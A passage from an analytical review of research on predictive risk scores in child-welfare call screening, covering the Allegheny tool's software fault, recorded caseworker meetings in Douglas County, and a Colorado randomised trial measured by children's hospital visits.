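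The explanation is plausible, but the gap would also have shrunk if staff had overridden the tool at random. Reversing a random share p of its decisions multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p, so reversing 30% would have cut it from 17.9 points to about 7.2, almost exactly the gap that Stapleton and colleagues found. The interviews make it unlikely that staff were choosing at random, but they took place in 2021, and the decisions date from 2016 to 2018. They also seem to involve the same 13 people as Kawakami and colleagues' study, so the two studies are not independent evidence of what screeners think.

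The accuracy measure also doesn't show whether the staff's changes were good ones. It counts a decision to screen in as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time by this measure, about as often as the tool or the staff. But the measure counts an investigation as a mistake even if it led to useful help that kept the child at home. It also scores the decisions the tool would have made by what happened after the staff's actual decisions, although an investigation can itself lead to removal. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that they can no longer say whether the tool or the staff was more accurate.

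### Screeners with the tool compared with screeners before it

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after August 2016 to test whether introducing the tool changed the gap. An agency deciding whether to give its screeners a score would learn more from this comparison than from Cheng and colleagues', which is more useful to an agency considering removing the humans. The two findings are compatible, because staff with the tool could have a smaller gap than both the tool alone and staff without it.

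The analysis covered 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, all of a type that staff can choose whether to screen in. Before the county introduced the tool, the screen-in rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals involving Black children than for those involving white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. Part of the original gap reflected differences in the referrals, such as the number of children and the type of allegation. Among referrals with similar characteristics and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points afterward.

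This is a much larger change than the 0.7 points in the extended analysis. The two studies cover different years, and one counts referrals while the other counts children. The years could matter because the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly grew back. Any before-and-after comparison may also reflect other changes, such as Pennsylvania's widening of its definition of child abuse at the end of 2014. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before the county began using the tool, which makes such explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

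The change was largest among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. For most of these referrals, staff see a default decision instead of a number. The tool's clearest effect therefore comes from cases in which nobody had to weigh a score and a supervisor only had to decide whether there was good enough reason to override the default. According to the paper, a score without such a default may have different effects.

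The gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 points or 48%. For this estimate, the researchers used referrals that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group, since the tool could not affect whether staff screened them in. The result is significant only at the 10% level. In 2024, Allegheny County quoted a larger reduction of 73% from an earlier draft, but that figure covered only screened-in referrals.

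A smaller gap could have come from worse decisions, so the researchers looked for two kinds of mistakes. The share of referrals that staff screened out but that led to a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. The share that staff screened in but that led to no removal within six months also fell slightly for both groups, although it rose among the highest-risk referrals. Investigators and judges do not see the score, so it could not have directly influenced these removals. This is the best evidence that the tool improved the screeners' decisions, but it relies on removal as the test of whether a child needed an investigation. Two of the three researchers built the tool, and both disclose an interest in a company that sells data-analytics consulting.

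### Accuracy and consistency between screeners

The county also commissioned an outside evaluation from two Stanford researchers. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred afterward. Among children whom staff screened in, the share who needed further action or had another referral within 60 days was larger after the tool was introduced, so staff seem to have become better at choosing whom to investigate. This improvement partly faded over time, and faster for Black children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate, mainly for children aged four to six.

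That second result may have nothing to do with the score. Before the county introduced the tool, staff had to send someone to check on any referred household with a child under seven before screening it out. The county lowered that age limit to four when it introduced the tool. It also gave screeners, who had mainly collected information for supervisors, a larger part in recommending decisions. The evaluation measures the combined effect of all these changes, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score.

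One of the county's three stated aims was to make screeners more consistent in how they use data. The evaluators expected the tool to help because everyone who handles a given referral sees the same score. They compared the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period, adjusting for differences in their cases. The screeners did not become significantly more or less alike in how often they screened children in or in how accurate they were, but with so few screeners, the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

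Rittenhouse and colleagues later calculated the gap between Black and white screen-in rates for each of 29 screeners and found that these gaps varied much less after the tool arrived. But the study included screeners who had handled as few as 20 calls in a period. If ten of those calls concerned Black children and ten concerned white children, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 22 percentage points. Some of the drop in variation could therefore reflect a change in how many calls each screener handled. Screeners could also have similar racial gaps and still disagree about which families to investigate.

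One of the screeners interviewed in 2021 thought that decisions had become "a little more consistent". None of these studies tested that directly, which would require giving several screeners the same referral, with and without the score. The available evidence does not show that the Allegheny tool made screeners less consistent, but the evidence that it made them more consistent is weak.

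## Wrong scores on the screen: the Allegheny software fault

Until February 2019, a software fault caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to show many call screeners the wrong risk score. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still look up each family's correct records. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the score shown and the correct one. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores about real children would be unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see whether screeners would follow them.

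### How often the score was wrong

While a screener is handling a call, the county's system keeps new information in temporary tables and moves it to permanent ones later. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), programmers had directed some of the tool's searches to the permanent tables, which did not yet contain the information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that faulty searches returned zeros. The model might therefore have scored a family with three earlier referrals as if it had none.

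The fault was hard to trace because the tool calculated about 1,000 variables, each with its own code, and saved too few intermediate steps for staff to check the calculations easily. The county admits that its original quality checks were inadequate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with nearly the same title by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, gives counts for 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017. The score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most errors were small. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) uses data up to July 2018, in which the average score on the screen was about one point too low. A 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues says the fault affected only "a small fraction of referrals", which may be true of large errors but not of errors in general.

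Even a small error could matter near 18, the removal score that triggered the default to screen in.

| | Default appeared | Default did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Default should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Default should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

The default was therefore missing from 69% of the referrals that should have had it. This complicates the finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the racial gap in screening fell most at scores of 18 to 20, because many of these referrals may have shown a number instead of the default during the fault. The two groups of referrals do not match exactly, because that study used scores from a newer version of the model. The fault also affects the county's outside evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, because all the decisions it studied from after the tool was introduced were made during the fault period. The county says the evaluation's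 results might have been stronger without the technical problems.

Changes to the records, rather than the software fault, caused some mismatches. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from later records, and by then staff might have named a different person as the alleged perpetrator. They expect such changes to have had little effect on scores. But if an investigation prompted staff to update the records, the decision to investigate could have changed the recalculated score.

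### Whether staff followed the wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions matched the corrected scores, which staff had not seen, better than the scores on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 in which staff could choose whether to screen in. If staff had relied only on the score, they would have screened in referrals that showed 13 but should have shown 17 as often as those that correctly showed 13. But when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They also screened in about 30% of referrals with the lowest scores on the screen, but very few of those with the lowest corrected scores.

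The outcomes of the investigations support these decisions. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, but they may have seen the same family history as the screener and been more willing to open a case when that history was long.

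Staff seem to have given the tool some weight. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45% after the county introduced it, but the rate for referrals that should have had the high-risk default rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led the agency to open a new case also rose, from 18% to 21%. The tool may therefore have helped despite its faults, although the county changed other screening rules at the same time.

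These results show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but they do not show how much a wrong score influenced them. The errors were not random, because a search can wrongly return zero only when there is something to find. The scores that were too low therefore probably belonged mostly to families with long records. A screener who never looked at the score and decided from the call and those records would have produced much the same pattern.

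Fogliato and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing referrals with the same corrected score, while adjusting for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. The odds that staff screened in a referral were about 1.7 times as high when the score shown was too low as when it was correct. The odds would have been equal if staff had corrected for the fault perfectly and the families were otherwise alike. Among referrals that staff screened in, the odds that the agency provided services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high for those with too-low scores.

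The most likely explanation is that these families were at greater risk than even the corrected score indicated, and that staff could tell. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that staff avoided wrongly screening out these cases. But staff might have screened in more of these cases if they had seen the right score, so the fault could have led them to miss some children. The researchers could not test this directly because neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

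### Scores that were too high

Staff seem to have been worse at correcting scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with the same score on the screen, adjusting for other differences. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if its score was too low than if it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that high scores may be harder to recognise as wrong, or that staff would rather investigate unnecessarily than miss a child in danger.

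The way the model used records may also have contributed. Some records lower the score, so the score could be too high if the tool missed one. In version 1, for example, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. But many screeners believed that contact with public services raised the score, so finding a missed benefits record would have given them no reason to think the score should be lower.

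A wrong default was harder to dismiss than a wrong number, because screening out the referral required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66% of all referrals with the default, but 57% of those that should not have had it. The difference could easily be due to chance rather than to staff correcting the errors. The later paper found only 41 referrals with a wrong default, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

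Referrals with a correct default are also a poor comparison, because their corrected scores are higher. Fogliato and colleagues instead compared referrals that had a wrong default with correctly scored referrals that had the same level of risk but no default. The estimated odds of screening in were about 2.4 times as high with the wrong default, and the screened-in referrals seemed less likely to lead to services. The first estimate had a p-value of 0.02, above the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that wrong defaults led to some unnecessary investigations, even though staff overrode many of the defaults.

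Missing defaults seem to have done less harm. When a referral should have had the default, staff screened it in about as often whether or not the default appeared. In most of these cases the displayed score still gave staff some warning, since only 10% of the scores were wrong by more than five points.

### Experienced and new screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could correct wrong scores only because they had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before August 2016, with 16 junior screeners, who started later, and 49 temporary screeners. They analysed 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019.

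Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled wrong scores. Senior and temporary screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral with no default when its score was too low than when the score was correct, and junior screeners were 15 points more likely. The groups may still differ by a few points, and junior screeners may have learned from senior colleagues in the same office. Even so, the result is encouraging, because the county still uses the tool in 2026, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and many of today's screeners have probably never worked without it.

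Senior screeners screened in referrals more often than junior ones at the same score, although the two groups handled referrals with similar average scores. Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score more closely. After adjusting for the referral's characteristics, the supervisor and the month, each extra point on the score was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance that a senior screener would screen in the referral, and 1.1 for a junior screener. Between scores of 1 and 20, this adds up to 15 percentage points for a senior screener and 21 for a junior one.

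These estimates imply that the gap between junior and senior screeners narrows as the score rises. At a score of 1, a junior screener is about 10 percentage points less likely than a senior one to screen in a similar referral. At 10 the gap is about 7 points, and at 20 it is about 4. Which screener takes the call therefore matters more for a family with a low score. The unequal weights bring the two groups closer at high scores because junior screeners start out less inclined to investigate, though under the disagreement formula unequal weights can also increase disagreement between workers.

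None of this shows that the score made staff less consistent. Junior screeners never worked without the tool, so we can't know how large the gap between them and senior screeners would have been without it. Supervisors said they sometimes gave senior screeners more complex cases, which could explain part of the gap. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted their model to individual screeners. Three already made decisions close to the tool's before it was introduced and did not follow it more closely afterwards, while the others did. If the people who had used the records least changed most, the tool may have made decisions more alike.

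The figures of 0.8 and 1.1 may also overstate the influence of the displayed score, since staff and the model were often responding to the same facts. Cheng and Chouldechova's results after the repair suggest this. For referrals involving Black or white children, each extra point on the score was associated with an increase in the chance of screening in of 0.6 percentage points during the fault and 1.9 afterwards. Decisions would match a correct score better even if staff never looked at it. But the county had also introduced version 2 of the model a few months earlier, and staff may have trusted it more.

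The fault also distorted comparisons between racial groups. Scores were too high more often for white children than for Black children. At the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving Black children, but the gap shrank to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error. A researcher who had only the displayed scores could have mistaken an effect of the fault for bias among staff.

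### Errors that the records would not reveal

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against wrong scores if they are free to disagree with them. The staff in this case were unusually well placed to do so. They had heard the caller's allegation, which version 1 of the model did not use, and another system held a correct copy of the information the tool had missed. They were also supposed to review the records before running the tool, so they could form a view of the family before seeing a wrong score.

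Other errors would leave no correct copy to find. If the county's data list one parent under two identification numbers, the tool may miss the records under the second, and so may a screener who searches for that parent. If an earlier caseworker recorded something false, the model may use it and the screener may believe it. The score would then match the screener's judgment, but the match would be little evidence that either was right, because both relied on the same mistake.

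A screener can also see the right facts but be unable to tell that the model gives them the wrong weight. In Allegheny County, changes in how agencies classified behavioural-health diagnoses made some of the model's variables much more or less common than they had been in the data used to build it. A screener could look up a parent's diagnosis, but to work out that the score was wrong, they would have needed to know the model's weights and how the classification had changed.

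Even when correct records exist, workers need time and a reason to read them. In a survey the county commissioned in the tool's first months, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some had already looked at the records, which would have helped them notice an error. Others said the score was already based on those records, but during the fault that was often untrue. In late 2017, when calls increased and the hotline was short of staff, screeners began sorting referrals by how serious they sounded before completing the usual review or running the tool. Some referrals they had put aside as not serious turned out to have high scores a week or two later.

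Individual screeners could make good decisions about families without discovering that the tool was broken. Nearly three-quarters of those surveyed said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. In some cases, they may have disagreed with a correct score. But the fault continued for about two years after the survey, because a single odd score looks like something peculiar to one family, and someone has to compare many odd scores to find a common cause. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has since added a way for staff to report scores that seem wrong, and in 2019 it was developing automatic alerts for unusual changes in the data.

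## Recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado

The Allegheny studies rely mostly on records of decisions and on interviews about them. In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers recorded teams of caseworkers as they discussed new referrals, opened a risk score and made a decision. The recordings come from a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score. Grimon and Mills ran the other such trial in Colorado.

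### The tool

In 2017 Douglas County, a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver, asked the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology to explore a model to help it choose which referrals to investigate. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports what the developers found when they scored old referrals. The county had screened in 46% of the children with the lowest score, of whom only 0.3% entered care within two years. It had screened out more than 40% of the children with the highest score, and 27% of those children came back to its attention and entered care within two years. That 27% is high enough to suggest that teams were missing something, although a later removal does not prove that the earlier report met the legal standard for an investigation.

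Like the Allegheny tool, the finished Douglas County Decision Aide scores each referral from 1 to 20 for the predicted chance of removal within two years. A referral with several children takes the highest child's score. Of the 460 predictors, 218 concern public benefits, 155 earlier contact with child-welfare services, 51 age and gender, 26 the people named on the new referral and their roles, and 10 open cases. The developers left out another 41 predictors related to race. They also chose lasso regression over a more accurate type of model. Lasso regression gives many predictors a weight of zero and makes it easier to see how the rest produce a score. Caseworkers benefited little from this because their screen showed only the score, on a dial, and a chart of the removal rate at each score.

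High scores seem to identify children at risk of serious harm. Among fatal and near-fatal cases in the Denver area, about 31% involved a child who had scored 19 or 20 in a referral more than 60 days earlier, although only 10% of referrals get those scores. This comparison makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because the developers used each child's highest earlier score, and a child with many referrals has more chances of a high one. Children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a fatal or near-fatal case. For Black children the figure was only 1.4, though the numbers were too small to show that the difference was real.

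### Why the score came last

About 85% of the county's referrals go to a RED ("read, evaluate, direct") team. Each team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and its members change daily. Two or three teams meet each morning to work through the previous day's referrals. The state's database matches families overnight, so the score is not ready in time for urgent decisions. When the recordings began, some referrals that arrived after 5 pm never got a score.

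The county had to decide when in the meeting a team should open the score. Seeing it first could save time and make the team less likely to look only for evidence that fitted its own first impression. But staff worried that a high score would lead a team to screen in a referral without further thought. In a four-week test before the trial, teams opened the score first for about two weeks, then switched to opening it only after making a preliminary decision. The county chose the second order, apparently based on staff feedback rather than a comparison of decisions.

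Staff also had three hours of training, including mock meetings. Trainers explained that the score summarised a family's history and did not show whether the new report met the threshold for opening a case. They did not teach the technical details, and some caseworkers later admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used.

Before launch, staff had also tried the tool on recent referrals. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what had happened to the family. Staff strongly agreed that the score helped them think more critically and look beyond the details of the new report. Real meetings were a harder test, because teams had a morning's work to get through and could not find out at the end whether the score had been right.

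### What happened in the meetings

The researchers recorded 52 meetings soon after the tool's launch, but only 41 recordings saved properly. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could see the score. Eiermann and colleagues timed each stage of the discussion and sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes twice, as a check. They could tell speakers apart within a meeting but not from one meeting to the next, so a few outspoken workers might account for many of the remarks. The caseworkers also knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them follow the procedure more carefully than usual.

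Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral, ranging from one minute to 40. They took about three minutes to read the family's history, four and a half to read the new report, and just under three for the first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

Most referrals were hard to decide for reasons unrelated to the score, so teams were often in doubt before they opened it. Callers left out important details. Parents in the middle of a divorce made accusations that were difficult to check. Some families had long histories with no obvious pattern, and staff had wide discretion over what was serious enough to investigate.

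When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers noted the match and moved on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. The score leaves out the new allegation, so a low score gives only limited support to a decision to screen out, but teams remembered this limitation mainly when the score contradicted their view.

Like staff in Allegheny County, these teams found scores in the middle of the scale frustrating. One team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, and then saw a score of 8. A caseworker said the score was "probably about how we're feeling".

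The chart of removal rates could have helped here. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, so an 8 indicated a fairly low risk. Teams could have chosen a removal rate above which they would normally investigate, but in the transcripts they discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the single large number drew their attention, or that the rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to seem useful. The score was also misleading because the developers had set the bands for the whole Denver area, where families are generally at higher risk than in Douglas County, so a 12 was probably higher than most scores in the county.

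### Explaining away a surprising score

Caseworkers talked most about the score when it surprised them. Some made a game of guessing it. One guessed 8, heard that the score was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and decided to stick with 8. When the score differed from what they expected, teams generally looked for faults in the tool rather than reconsidering the referral. They said that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, or that it lacked context.

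The complaint about the past was partly right. When one team wanted to investigate a referral in which a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, a caseworker pointed out that without the family's history the score would have been a 1, because the tool did not account for the injury. This omission is a good reason to investigate a family despite a low score, but a weaker reason to dismiss a high score. Another team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. But the model's weights come from families who also had past problems, many of which the agency had investigated.

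When caseworkers explained a score by pointing to particular risk factors, they were mostly guessing. They thought the score was especially sensitive to parents' drinking, sexual abuse and allegations involving young children. In one case, the new report alleged alcohol abuse but added that the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team blamed the alcohol for a score it considered too high. The model did not use the content of the new report, so the drinking could have raised the score only if it had affected the family's earlier records. Another caseworker thought a score was low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge. The model did not use parents' criminal records, but caseworkers could see court records on their own screens and seem to have assumed that the model used them too.

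The argument about missing context was the strongest. Caseworkers knew which callers were likely to be reliable, how custody arrangements worked, and what help a family already had. In four cases, they justified screening out the call by noting that a social worker was already involved or that the parents had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor. The model counted open cases, but that does not undermine their reasoning, because state rules allowed the existing social worker to handle the new concern.

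Teams could also use context as an excuse to discount a score. One team screened out a report of suspected neglect with a score of 19, and a caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. These facts may have shown that the current report fell short of neglect, but they did little to explain why the family's history should be less worrying than the score implied. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so they could not tell which explanations were sound.

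### Two changed decisions and a flat line

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times from screening out the report to taking action. The first was a report of alleged physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to seriously consider that the child's cuts might be more than scratches. The second was a report of alleged sexual abuse, which the team had planned to screen out because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation of both.

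In the case of the cuts, the score made the team less certain, so they looked at the evidence again. That may well have been an improvement. More often, caseworkers kept their first decision. One was surprised by a score but said "it doesn't really actually change my mind".

The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to screen in referrals with higher scores. In a logistic regression, each extra point was associated with a change of −0.02 in the log-odds of screening in (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which was not statistically significant. They took this as confirmation that scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider.

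The 95% confidence interval for the score's coefficient runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. At the upper end, moving from a score of 1 to a score of 20 would triple the odds of screening in a referral, which could mean a rise in probability from 60% to 82%. The data therefore do not rule out a link as strong as the one among junior screeners in Allegheny County, whose chance of screening in a referral rose by 21 percentage points over the same range. Eiermann and colleagues do not state how many referrals the regression included, or whether it included only those for which a team saw the score.

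Even a clear link between the score and teams' decisions would not have shown that the score influenced anyone, because teams and the model both draw on the family's history. In referrals from before the tool existed, the share of children screened in was 46% at a score of 1 and a little under 60% at a score of 20. The confidence interval also includes a link of that size. The regression therefore cannot show whether the tool changed anything, and the transcripts are better evidence that teams discounted it.

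### The randomised trial

*Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025), by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, avoids this problem by comparing teams with and without the score. The county randomly assigned teams either to open the score after their first discussion or to decide without it. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long trial.

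The effects were small. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They describe this as suggestive evidence that caseworkers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating unnecessarily.

The county's procedures could have had the same effect. Vaithianathan and colleagues planned for managers to review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to screen out, but planned only a periodic look back at low-scoring referrals that a team screened in. In one recorded meeting, caseworkers worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn their decision to screen out a referral. Some of the extra investigations may therefore have happened because workers expected to have to defend themselves, and not because of anything they learned about the family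 from the score.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an estimate, from an earlier 2023 draft of the trial paper, that the tool cut processing time per referral by about 5%. If the whole saving came from the meeting, it would amount to about 36 seconds of a 12-minute discussion. This is weak evidence against the idea that reconciling a score with clinical judgement leaves workers stuck in doubt, since doubt would tend to prolong a discussion. But shorter discussions aren't necessarily better, and teams may have saved time by stopping as soon as a score matched their view.

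The draft also found that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, which suggests that at least some of the discounting in Douglas County was sensible. Participants in the demand-forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong generally failed to make this adjustment.

The design probably made the tool's effect look smaller than it was. The county drew its teams from about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, so the same caseworker could see scores one morning and work without them the next. Staff had also seen scores for every referral during the four-week test. If they had learned from the scores to take long histories more seriously, they could have done so in meetings without a score too, and the trial would have missed this benefit.

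Small effects would also have been hard to detect. Two or three teams a morning, with about five referrals each, would handle roughly 2,500 to 3,750 referrals in a year. If half of those went to teams with the score, the trial could reliably detect only changes of about five percentage points or more in the overall screen-in rate. Among referrals with high scores, which are less common in Douglas County than elsewhere around Denver, the change would have to be larger. A result described as "slightly more likely" could therefore mean almost no effect or a fairly important one.

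All three of the trial's authors also worked on the transcript study, so the two studies are not fully independent either, though none of the three helped develop the tool. Both studies also describe an early period. The developers have since updated the model, and teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic, so caseworkers in 2026 may use the score differently.

### Discounting and disagreement

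A team can take a score seriously without changing its decision. For example, suppose a team rates its concern about a family at 30 out of 100, investigates at 50 or above, and sees a score that corresponds to 80. If the team gives the score a weight of 0.3, its concern rises to 45 and it still screens the referral out. The weight would have to reach 0.4 to change the decision. So the fact that two decisions changed does not show that caseworkers ignored every other score, although their remarks suggest that they often gave surprising scores very little weight.

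The order of the meeting may have contributed to this. Caseworkers opened the score after they had spent about ten minutes forming a view and had agreed on it in front of colleagues, which may have strengthened the attachment to first impressions that Munro described. But if a team sees a 19 first, it cannot easily work out what it would have thought without the score, so a later match between the team and the tool would be weaker evidence that either was right. The recorded teams all had the same instructions, so the transcripts cannot be used to tell which order leads to better decisions.

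Discounting a score does not in itself make decisions less reliable. A surprising score adds disagreement only if some teams follow it and others dismiss it, which could have happened in Douglas County. In both cases where the decision changed, one caseworker spoke up after seeing the score, and a team without that person might not have changed it. But the score might also have helped teams agree on referrals where their own views differed.

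Teams were sometimes inconsistent without the score. In simulations before launch, staff reviewed referrals that real teams had already handled and sometimes reached different decisions.

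## Field trials in which a score changed or improved decisions

In Douglas County, researchers tested whether a score changed screening teams' decisions. In a second randomised trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills also used hospital records to test whether decisions made with a score kept children safer. Their results are the strongest evidence against the claim that scores make caseworkers' decisions worse.

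### A trial that used hospital records

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where three or four teams of about five people meet each weekday morning. A team writes down the details of a referral, and someone reads the caller's account aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looks up the score, and the team talks until everyone agrees on what to do. The county screens in about 30% of children, compared with about half nationally.

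Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly decided whether teams would see a score for each household. For households without a visible score, the tool showed nothing and the note-taker wrote "No Score". A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, unlike in Douglas County, where the draw was by team and day, so a family could have a score the first time and none the second. Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down a score for at least 73% of the children who had one.

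To judge the decisions, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They started counting 30 days after the referral, to leave out visits that an investigation might prompt. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

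| Outcome | Average per child without a score | Change with a score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits for an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
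| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Visits at which a doctor recorded maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The 21% fall in injuries amounts to about one fewer injury visit for every 30 children. The fall in the harm index is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. Much of the improvement was among the children who were harmed most. About 1.5% of children without a score were among the most harmed 1% of the whole sample, compared with 0.6% of those with a score, a difference of about 20 children.

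Families do not seem to have avoided hospitals, because the total number of visits did not change significantly. For 11% of the children who should have had a score, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. Those children fared about as well as the children without a score, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

### Better choices without more visits to high scorers

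Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high scorers more often, than teams without it. Both groups screened in referrals at about the same rate across the range of scores. Researchers in Douglas County found a similar pattern, but the hospital results here suggest that a score can be useful even when the screen-in rate doesn't rise with it.

Grimon and Mills point out that good decisions need not follow the score, because the legal decision depends on the new allegation and another visit may not help a family the agency already knows very much. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year.

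To test whether teams chose better with the score, Grimon and Mills looked at the children whom teams screened out. The random draw meant that children in the two groups faced the same danger on average, and screened-out children were not investigated. If those in one group were later harmed less, that group's teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower for children screened out by teams that had the score, although the result was significant only at the 10% level.

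Two other tests support the same conclusion. In the first, investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams had screened in with the score and 6% of those screened in without it. The second covered children with scores from 16 to 20. When teams did not have the score, the children they investigated had a lower harm index for the previous six months than the children they did not investigate, which is the opposite of what an agency would want. When teams had the score, this gap disappeared, even though they could not see medical records.

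Grimon and Mills studied the notes that teams wrote during their discussions to see how a score based on a family's past could help them choose well for other reasons. Teams with a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The researchers suggest that because the score summed up the family's history, teams were free to think about what had changed. If so, the teams were roughly taking the score as given and adding only what was new, as the worker should in the example of the boy with a bruise.

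The notes are only weak evidence for this explanation, though it is plausible. A team that has just seen a high score may write "history" to account for the number without thinking any differently about the new report. The discussions also changed only slightly. Grimon and Mills trained a program to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had a score. Given notes from one team with a score and one without, it would identify which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Teams with a score probably did not do much less searching, since they usually wrote down the family's details before opening it, and their discussions were not significantly shorter.

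### Cases in which teams were unsure

Grimon and Mills counted a referral as uncertain if the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unknown" or "unclear", which was true for 52% of the children. Having a score did not affect how often these signs of uncertainty appeared, or how often a discussion lasted 15 minutes or more. By these measures, trying to reconcile the score with their own judgement did not leave teams in more doubt.

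The measures are crude. A question mark may only mean that nobody knew where the father lived, and a worker unsure whether to trust the score or a colleague's opinion might write nothing down. But the measures come from thousands of real decisions, half of them made without a score, while most of the evidence that scores add doubt comes from interviews with people who all had the tool.

The benefits were almost entirely in the uncertain cases. When the notes showed uncertainty, children with a score had a harm index about 0.10 standard deviations lower than those without one, but the score made no difference in cases where the notes showed no uncertainty. With a score, the index was also 0.11 lower in cases with long discussions and about 0.3 lower for children who had a relevant hospital visit in the six months before the referral. Consistent with this, supervisors and some screeners in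 Allegheny County told researchers that they used the score when they were already unsure.

The comparison by uncertainty has a problem, because teams kept writing notes after they saw the score. If the score changed which cases got a question mark, the uncertain cases with a score may differ from those without one. Comparing cases by earlier hospital visits avoids this problem, because the visits happened before the draw. But children with such visits also came to much more harm afterwards, so better decisions could prevent more harm among them.

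The trial provides little evidence about disagreement between workers. Each referral went to only one team, so the trial can't show whether two teams with the same score would have agreed more or less often than two teams without it.

### How far to trust the estimates

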